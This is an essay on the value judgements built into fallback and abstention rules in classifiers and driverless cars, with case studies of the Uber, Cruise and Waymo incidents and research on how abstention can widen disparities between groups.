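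Douglas explains why hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would not solve the problem. Most of the borderline slides came from the rats on the two higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those livers from other signs of poisoning. If borderline slides had been equally common among dosed and undosed rats, either labelling rule would have shifted both counts by about the same amount, and the difference between them would hardly have changed. Similarly, a classifier's rule for unclear cases affects one group of people more than another if unclear cases are more common in that group.

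### Error costs in a classifier

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) applies the argument to classifiers with two categories. In one example, a bank trains a model to accept or reject loan applicants. A bank that wants to grow will assign a higher cost to turning away good customers, and a cautious bank to lending to bad ones. Training on the same records with different costs produces different models. The records do not determine the right costs, so Karaca concludes that the people who build the model have to make social value judgements. Measuring how often the finished model is right on test data involves no such judgement.

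Karaca also treats the choice of performance measure as purely factual, which is harder to accept. For rare conditions such as cancer, Karaca recommends the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of cancers found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of cancers missed. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 cancers and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.800. One more false alarm lowers the score to 0.796, and one more missed cancer lowers it to 0.794. Using the score at this point therefore means treating a missed cancer as about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Few doctors would choose that ratio, and Karaca says a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. But anyone who picks the model with the best F1 score applies a ratio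 of this kind.

Other philosophers disagree about how far the argument reaches. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that design choices inside the program involve values, as do the data and the final decisions. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, argues that some arguments based on the fact that data never single out one model reach their conclusions too quickly, because designers can have purely factual reasons for preferring one algorithm. But Sterkenburg agrees that value judgements enter when designers put those reasons into practice.

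The case for fallbacks does not depend on this dispute, because even if a model's probabilities were perfect, somebody would still have to decide what the system should do about a 30% chance of a tumour. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) makes the general point that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### Reporting probabilities and hedging claims

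Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted Rudner's reasoning but disputed its premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who act on them. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be enough for a vet vaccinating a monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of them.

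Jeffrey adds that applying the strictest standard to everyone would not help either, because that standard would be wrong for every less demanding use. His argument also counts against the idea that "when in doubt, refuse" is a neutral policy for an AI system.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal, arguing that to report a probability of 71% is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 71%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that the objection was one of the weightiest against his view. In machine learning, the dispute becomes a practical question about calibration. A developer who presents a score as a probability has judged it accurate enough to use, and a score accurate enough for recommending films may not be accurate enough for diagnosing tumours.

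Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's proposal. Scientists who lack a reliable probability can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from a given assumption. The pathologists, for example, could have reported two tumour counts, one including every borderline slide and one including none. Douglas has objected that scientists must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic, and that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error for claims like that.

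But heavily hedged claims may be of little use. *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2022) argues that hedging can violate a "no-passing-the-buck principle", under which scientists should give their judgement when they can and a public debate needs it.

### A probability on a screen and a bolt on a door

Jeffrey's proposal works well for a program that shows a radiologist the probability of a tumour. The radiologist might order a biopsy at 5% for a healthy patient but only at 20% for a frail one, for whom the procedure is more dangerous. If a scan is too unusual for any probability to be reliable, the program can follow Betz and display a message that the scan differs from the training data.

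Some value judgements remain even so. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot avoid them, partly because of the form in which they must report results. If a hospital wants each scan marked red, amber or green, someone has to decide where amber begins. Someone must also decide how unusual a scan has to be before the warning appears. A developer could display all the raw numbers instead, but a radiologist with 200 scans to read might not have time to use them.

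A door that opens by face recognition is different, because it cannot act on a hedged claim. "This may be an employee" could be true, but the door must still either open or stay shut. Jeffrey describes a similar difference between betting and skating. Someone who is unsure whether the ice will hold can bet less money on it, but a skater cannot limit how far they will fall in if it breaks. Some machines can take intermediate actions, such as a car slowing down, but these have their own drawbacks.

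Jeffrey and Betz would both accept that operating the door involves a value judgement. Jeffrey leaves it to whoever acts on the probability, and Betz wants decision-makers to choose their level of caution on ethical or political grounds. They deny only that scientists need to make the judgement for the people who act. When a system acts by itself, nobody can make the judgement later, so whoever programmed the fallback has already made it. A vendor can let customers change the threshold, but the default still determines the outcome for every customer who leaves it alone.

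### Is abstaining neutral?

In *Abstaining machine learning*, Schuster (2025) compares a classifier's abstention with what philosophers call suspension of judgement. A person who suspends judgement has considered a question and neither believes nor disbelieves a given answer. Schuster separates abstention on outliers from abstention on ambiguous cases, which correspond roughly to novel and ambiguous inputs. She also distinguishes systems where engineers add abstention to an ordinary classifier from those where they build it into the learning algorithm.

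Abstention can be neutral about the answer, since a classifier that abstains on a tumour favours neither "benign" nor "malignant". But to decide when the classifier should abstain, someone has to judge how bad it is not to answer. That judgement is built into the threshold of an attached rejector, or into a merged rejector's penalty or reward for abstaining, such as the 0 in Kang and colleagues' image experiment.

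The action that follows an abstention is usually not neutral. While a doctor is undecided about a tumour, the patient has an operation, has another test or waits. Waiting is harmless if the tumour is benign and dangerous if it is malignant. If a program abstains and nobody follows up, the patient is treated the same as if the program had answered "benign".

Criminal courts openly separate belief from action. A juror who is unsure whether the defendant is guilty must vote to acquit, even without believing that the defendant is innocent. Lawyers base their defence of this rule on the value judgement that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

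Abstaining is closest to neutral when the decision can wait. If a program leaves some photographs in a family archive unlabelled, nobody loses much, and a relative can identify the people in them next year.

### How the judgement stays hidden

The jury's rule is public, so people can argue about it. A similar ranking of harms in software can be hard to find, even for the people who wrote the program.

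The value judgement may lie in a loss function that treats all errors alike, such as the one Schuster uses to explain how classifiers learn to label breast tumours. Schuster offers it only as an illustration, but a programmer who adopts that loss unchanged treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. This judgement is easy to overlook because, as Karaca notes, weighting all errors equally in training amounts to maximising accuracy, which sounds like an uncontroversial goal. Douglas describes a similar habit in statistics, where researchers usually take their significance level (the standard for counting a result as real) from the tradition of their field or from their software.

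The ranking can also lie in the last branch of a program. Suppose a clinic uses software to sort referral letters and book appointments:

```
if category == "urgent":
    book(days=2)
elif category == "routine":
    book(days=84)
else:
    book(days=84)
```

The word "else" covers every letter the classifier could not place, including letters that are illegible or in another language. Those patients wait twelve weeks, even if their letters are urgent, so keeping early appointments free takes priority over avoiding their delay. The programmer may have added the last two lines only to stop the program from crashing, and some programming languages require a branch for every case. A colleague who checks the code will probably read these lines as error handling.

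Finally, people may record the resulting harm as a technical failure. If a patient with an urgent letter becomes seriously ill during the twelve weeks, the incident report might correctly give the cause as "poor scan quality", and the clinic might buy a better scanner. Fewer letters would then reach the last branch, but patients whose letters did would still wait twelve weeks, because nobody had asked whether that was the right response to an unreadable letter. Similarly, people could describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian as a failure to classify her, and never ask what the car should have done while its software was unsure.

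### The people in "other"

In *Enacting Silence*, Star and Bowker (2007) study what they call residual categories, which hold whatever a classification system cannot formally represent and often appear on forms as "other" or "none of the above". They are concerned with the people who end up in these categories and the silence that forms around them, and they regard this as an ethical and political problem as well as a technical one.

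The clinic's last branch is a residual category without a name. A patient whose letter is in Polish and a patient whose doctor has terrible handwriting have little in common, but the software treats them identically. If the clinic records only "routine, 84 days" for both, its managers cannot find out how many such patients there were or what they needed, so they have no evidence for adding a category or hiring a translator. If engineers train the next version on these records, it may learn to classify letters in Polish as routine.

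An explicit "other" is better than a wrong label in that staff can at least count the cases and look into them. It can also benefit the person concerned. If unplaced letters went to a nurse the same day, the patients who sent them might get more careful attention than those with routine letters. How people in a residual category fare depends largely on the action attached to it.

### Where there is little or nothing to judge

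Some fallbacks involve no trade-off. If the clinic's software cannot read a letter because the page is upside down, it can rotate the image and try again. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves no patient worse off, so nobody has to weigh one person's interests against another's. Karaca describes a similar case for whole models. If one model finds more of the true cases than another and also raises fewer false alarms, it is the better choice however serious each kind of error is. But these rates are averages, so the better model might miss more tumours in young women, and choosing it would then involve a trade-off.

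In other cases a value judgement is necessary but hardly controversial. In the earlier road example, braking hard for nothing has a penalty of 1 and slowing down has a penalty of 0.5. If an unclear object has a 3% chance of being a person, slowing is the best action for anyone who considers hitting a person more than about 17 times as bad as a needless hard stop. People who disagree about whether the right figure is 100 or 100,000 can still agree that the car should slow down.

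A fallback that results from an oversight is harder to classify. The clinic's programmer may never have thought about illegible letters, in which case they made no judgement. Betz similarly points out that it is not obvious which values a scientist adopts by rolling a die to settle an arbitrary choice. Rudner's claim was about what accepting a hypothesis involves, not what scientists think when they accept one.

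Unlike a die, the clinic's software sends every unplaced letter the same way. The effect is the same as if someone had decided that these patients could wait, though it would be unfair to conclude that the programmer cares little about them. In Douglas's view, people have a duty to weigh the consequences of an error when they can foresee them. Once someone at the clinic has noticed where the illegible letters go, keeping the twelve-week wait is a decision that the clinic can reasonably be asked to defend.

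## What have fallback actions done in driverless cars?

A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so if its software cannot classify an object ahead and does nothing, the car keeps driving towards it. Driverless cars are also better documented than most automated systems. They log what their sensors detect, accident investigators publish some of those logs, and companies that recall a vehicle in the United States must describe the defect to the government. In the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases below, the fallback guarded against one kind of error but exposed somebody to another.

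### Uber: an object labelled "other"

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator in the car was supervising the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, used Uber's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

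According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other" (unknown), and used these labels to predict what they would do. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and combined this goal with the vehicle's past positions to predict its path. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". The software assumed that such objects would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

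Whenever an object's label changed, the software also stopped using its earlier positions. A person pushing a bicycle partly resembles several categories, and the label changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
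| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. An object that starts in the left-turn lanes and keeps moving right is crossing the road, whatever it is, but the software discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her label. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. She was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car into her path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her.

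A second fallback then took effect. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

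Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because the system raised false alarms, which could have led to needless extreme manoeuvres. The concern was real, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. The delay protected people in the car and those following it from needless braking, but put anyone in front of the car at greater risk. It also relied heavily on the operator, because Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking in autonomous mode. The two companies considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

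Discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions probably mattered more than the delay. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, a car that started braking 2.6 seconds before impact would have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's original braking limits, and it had about 50. Better path prediction could therefore have prevented the emergency. Ignoring where she had been made nobody safer, so this part of the design was not a trade-off between two errors.

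After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. With that jerk limit, braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed at which the car hit the pedestrian from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph.

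Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its new software and reported that the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. The new version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much each one helped. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking hard for a false alarm at 45 mph, with another car close behind, could be more dangerous.

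### Cruise: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

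In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs these events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Parts of the reports are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The car used several fallbacks that night. Its software stopped tracking the pedestrian consistently about two seconds before the car hit her, although a camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. The software still detected something in the road ahead, and braked because an unidentified obstacle might be a person. Uber's software had used nearly the opposite assumption about unknown objects. The car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but the software sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact.

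According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would often pull over out of traffic after a collision, but after some collisions it would stay where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. The pedestrian was low on the ground, where the car's body blocked much of the view from its lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light).

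Engineers call the intended end state of a fallback action a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, and means a stable, stopped state that a car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this state need not carry the lowest risk. Pulling over after a minor side collision clears the lane and protects passengers and following drivers from a second crash, but it is far more dangerous than staying put if a person is under the car.

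The car started moving about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, because quickly clearing the lane is not worth the risk of moving when nobody knows where the injured person is. Waiting would usually block traffic for a few more seconds and add some risk of a second collision. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis blocked streets, may have influenced the design, in which case an attempt to correct one fallback made another more dangerous.

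A more general fallback stopped the dragging. The trapped pedestrian's legs caused a wheel to slip, and the software responded to the loss of traction by slowing the car to a halt, without ever identifying the cause. The car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 metres). A simple rule to stop when the car did not move as expected worked better here than a specific response based on a wrong diagnosis.

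Cruise recalled 950 systems and changed the software so that the car would have remained stationary in this collision. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That would be rare for a single car, but a large fleet can cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have one to ten such collisions on average over 100 million miles.

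Some Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic", and this exact sequence, in which the pedestrian passed from one car's path to another's, may well have been hard to foresee. The designers could still have asked whether a car should move when its software has lost track of a person nearby.

### Waymo: when the whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

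Asking for confirmation is a sensible fallback for a single car at one broken signal. If a remote worker replies within ten seconds, the delay is small and drivers behind can usually cope. Waymo adopted the procedure early in its deployment and reports that it worked during smaller outages. But in a large outage, the delay depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation at the same time.

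Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet's cars normally send staff 600 requests an hour, for unrelated reasons. Chance alone would hardly ever push the total above 700, so a company with enough staff to answer 2,400 an hour would have ample capacity for normal demand. But a power cut gives many cars the same unusual input at the same time, and requests might rise to 3,000 an hour. The backlog then grows by 600 an hour, so a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits 15 minutes, even though staff answer each request as quickly as before.

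Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release certain cars before the rest could move. A system that handles each request separately may answer a car at the back of the queue while the cars ahead still block it. Smith also speculated that the outage could have cut the cars' wireless connections, or that the cars' software might have rejected the staff's suggestions. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but mentions neither possibility.

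The drivers stuck behind the cars had not agreed to wait for Waymo's staff, and delays can be much more serious for an ambulance. Smith has argued for adding a minimum requirement to the definition of minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as a less automated vehicle, one that still depends on a person to take over.

Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to park. It also announced updates that would give the cars information about power outages and let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". If this means only that cars proceed with less certainty, it reduces delays but increases the chance that a car enters a junction when it should have waited. People on foot and in other cars would bear much of that risk. Outage information could reduce both delays and wrong entries, because a dark signal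 is much easier to interpret when the software has data showing that the whole district has lost power. Waymo does not give figures that would separate the effect of this information from the effect of accepting less certainty.

A company could hire enough staff for a citywide blackout, but most of them would have little to do on ordinary days. It could also set a time limit, after which a car still waiting for staff to respond moves to a safe place. That limit would need testing with many cars at once, because a test of one car would show only that the fallback works when staff are free.

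People can also trigger a cautious fallback deliberately. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which then stopped until somebody removed the cones. The method worked because the cars responded predictably, which also helps a firefighter who needs to stop one. Making the cars harder to stop would therefore make them harder for firefighters to stop too. If enough people took part, asking remote staff to deal with each cone could overload them, as the blackout did.

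### Waymo: cars that recognised the danger and drove on

In several of Waymo's recalls, the software had detected at least part of the problem before the car did the wrong thing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had stopped, or begun to stop, but some then drove on while the signals were still active. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change to the software that predicts what other road users will do, the cars sometimes calculated that they were blocking such a vehicle, and moved.

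The cars had therefore recognised the bus, but gave too much weight to keeping out of its way. The feature guarded against obstructing a priority vehicle but exposed children to a passing car. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour. It changed the software so that staying stopped took priority. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, states that US regulators had opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the known violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

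Floods led to a simpler failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a 40 mph road in April 2026 that detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Slowing was the best action for most unclear objects in the earlier road example, but a slower car can still lose control in deep water, so slowing is useful only if the car then stops before reaching it. As a temporary remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, which avoids the unrecognised input but doesn't change the response to it.

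The evidence on freeway construction is more mixed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones six times. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so it is unclear whether those cars recognised the zone.

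The two failures need different remedies. A better detector helps a car that missed the signs, but does little for one that detected the cones and still treated the closed lane as the safer choice. Waymo addressed both problems in June by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight against other hazards, and making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down is a fallback for partial recognition, and it protects workers even when the software can't confirm that the car is in a construction zone.

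The incursions continued. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a "traffic break" on a freeway, briefly driving onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or deal with an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A human driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually slow down and stay behind the police.

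California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited repeated incursions into active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to stop freeway rides in California.

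On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over a problem with closed freeway lanes. It attributed the problem to unusual circumstances, so it is unclear whether the cars had recognised the closures. At the end of the month, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

A second recall filed the same day concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November. An instruction to stop normally still applies when a passing van hides the officer. Uber's and Cruise's software had similarly lost useful information about a person moments after recording it. In such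 cases, the safer fallback is often to keep acting on the last reliable observation until new evidence replaces it.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

Waymo's overall safety figures are much better than these recalls might suggest. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November.

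The low crash rate can be accurate and the regulator's concern still justified. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed construction lane. A fleet with 95% fewer crashes would have five. Three of those five could happen in closed construction lanes, making the fleet three times as dangerous there as human drivers, without changing the 95% figure. A crash rate also excludes cases where a car enters a work zone and happens to miss everyone, even though the barrier between traffic and workers has failed.

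If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban may increase the risk of injury for passengers who switch to ordinary taxis. The overall crash figure does not show whether the cars are safer there, because it does not separate freeways from city streets. To compare the risks to passengers and workers, the regulator would need separate crash rates for freeway travel and an estimate of how often an incursion is likely to injure a worker.

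## Who pays when a system falls back?

When Waymo takes its cars off the freeway, road workers become safer and passengers have to find another way to travel. Many other systems also shift burdens between people when they decline a case, because someone then has to review it, wait for a decision or go without. The people who wait are often those least like the people in the training data, and few of them had any say in the threshold for declining a case.

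### When abstaining leaves a group behind

A classifier that withholds its least confident answers usually gets a higher share of the rest right. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether accuracy improves for every group. They trained standard classifiers on five datasets, each with a misleading clue that often accompanies the right answer, and then gradually raised the confidence required to answer. In the table, the "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier answers everything.

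| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the classifier abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photographs) | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photographs) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lung or not | A support device, such as a chest drain | Rises, then falls |
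| CivilComments (448,000 online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the classifier answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, the worst group tended to be blond men, who appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. In that group, the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

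In the X-ray example, this could harm patients. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no drain, and these may be the people nobody has diagnosed or treated. If the classifier reports no fluid with high confidence, it does not abstain, so the doctor who reviews uncertain cases never sees the X-ray.

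Jones and colleagues chose datasets already known to contain misleading clues. For the X-rays, they also selected training images so that the device and the diagnosis matched in 90% of them. The effects in an ordinary hospital system could therefore be much smaller.

### Confident mistakes

The explanation lies in how confidence is distributed within each group. Jones and colleagues give every prediction a signed confidence, which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of a group's predictions with a signed confidence below $\tau$, the accuracy of the answers that remain is

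$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

The numerator counts the confident right answers, and $F(-\tau)$ counts the confident wrong ones.

Take an invented population with 1,000 people in a majority and 100 in a minority. In both groups the signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 1 for the majority and on −0.5 for the minority. A threshold of 1 has these effects:

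| Group | Right, answering everyone | Wrong, answering everyone | Right, with threshold | Wrong, with threshold | Withheld | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 841 | 159 | 500 | 23 | 477 | 84% → 96% |
| Minority | 31 | 69 | 7 | 31 | 62 | 31% → 18% |

The threshold removed 136 of the majority's 159 errors but only 38 of the minority's 69, and it also removed most of the minority's right answers. A manager would probably still report it as a success, because overall accuracy rose from 79% to 90%.

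As a baseline, Jones and colleagues imagine a system that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but selects them without regard to group. In this example, such a system would be right in about 52% of the minority cases it answered. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this baseline for their worst groups.

Jones and colleagues also proved that, for a common class of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts lower. Real distributions are often lopsided, which may explain why some groups' accuracy rose and then fell.

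### Whose cases go unanswered

A group can also lose out because the system answers fewer of its cases. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) measured this for three pretrained models that compare a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". The paper set one threshold for all groups, intended to answer 80% of the pictures. On the Waterbirds dataset, it first measured confidence as the difference between the two highest raw scores, which ranks pictures in the same order as softmax when there are only two classes. The models answered the least-answered group at a rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. With a gap of 22 points, a system that answers 80% of all pictures answers only 58% of that group's.

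Placing the same bird on a different background changed the score, so the score partly measured whether the bird matched its surroundings. Using the highest raw score alone cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among the answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

The same change did badly on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Coverage became slightly less even for one model and only modestly more even for the other two, while errors in the worst setting rose by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with the original score plus random noise. Pure noise would treat every group alike because it contains no information about the inputs. For one of the three models on NICO++, some amount of noise did at least as well as the new score on both evenness and accuracy. Someone who adopts a "fairer" confidence score without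 such a comparison may get little more than the effect of added noise.

Coverage is equal across groups at every possible threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. Almost any difference between groups in picture quality or typical background will break this condition, although coverage can still happen to be equal at the one threshold in use.

Abstention rates sometimes differ between groups other than those people worry about most. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict whether a pupil will answer a mathematics question correctly, with abstention set at 20%. The rates for female pupils, male pupils and those of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%, but the rate was 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. The paper does not treat this difference as unfair. Whether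 it is unfair depends on what happens after the model abstains, because a pupil whose case goes to a teacher might get more attention or might wait longer.

### Remedies and what they cost

Jones and colleagues tested one remedy that is applied during training, before anybody sets a threshold. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst, rather than the average loss, which a small group hardly affects. Models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before they abstained on any inputs, and abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst groups too. Small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method needs a group label for every training example, so it cannot help groups that the training data doesn't label.

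Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, propose a system that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. It first searches a classifier's predictions for suspicious patterns. In their example, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of others with that degree. When a new case fits such a pattern, the system finds the most similar people inside and outside a favoured group and compares their outcomes. A confident prediction that looks unfair goes to a human reviewer, along with the reasons for suspicion.

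If a prediction looks unfair and is also uncertain, the system reverses it without human review, on the assumption that it was probably wrong. Lenders and colleagues report that among the cases the system decides itself, groups differ less in both errors and favourable decisions. In cases passed to a human reviewer, fairness depends on that reviewer.

A third proposal changes when the system abstains. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), abstention based on confidence falls disproportionately on small subgroups. Its method abstains only if the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. The data on a small subgroup rarely contain that much evidence, so being small does not make abstention more likely. But the system then gives answers about people on whom it has little data, and some of them will be harmed by wrong answers instead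 of delays.

Handing a case to a human reviewer may itself disadvantage the person it concerns. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender whose model withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Predictions are more likely to be uncertain for applicants from groups with sparse credit histories. Of two people equally likely to repay, one could therefore get a quick, consistent decision while the other gets a slower one that depends on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference can count as a detriment under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold for withholding predictions makes no reference to a protected group.

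They prefer "selective friction", in which the officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They consider this legally safer but do not claim it leads to better decisions. People often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, so an officer might give a flagged guess more weight than it deserves.

### Unreadable photographs in Thai clinics

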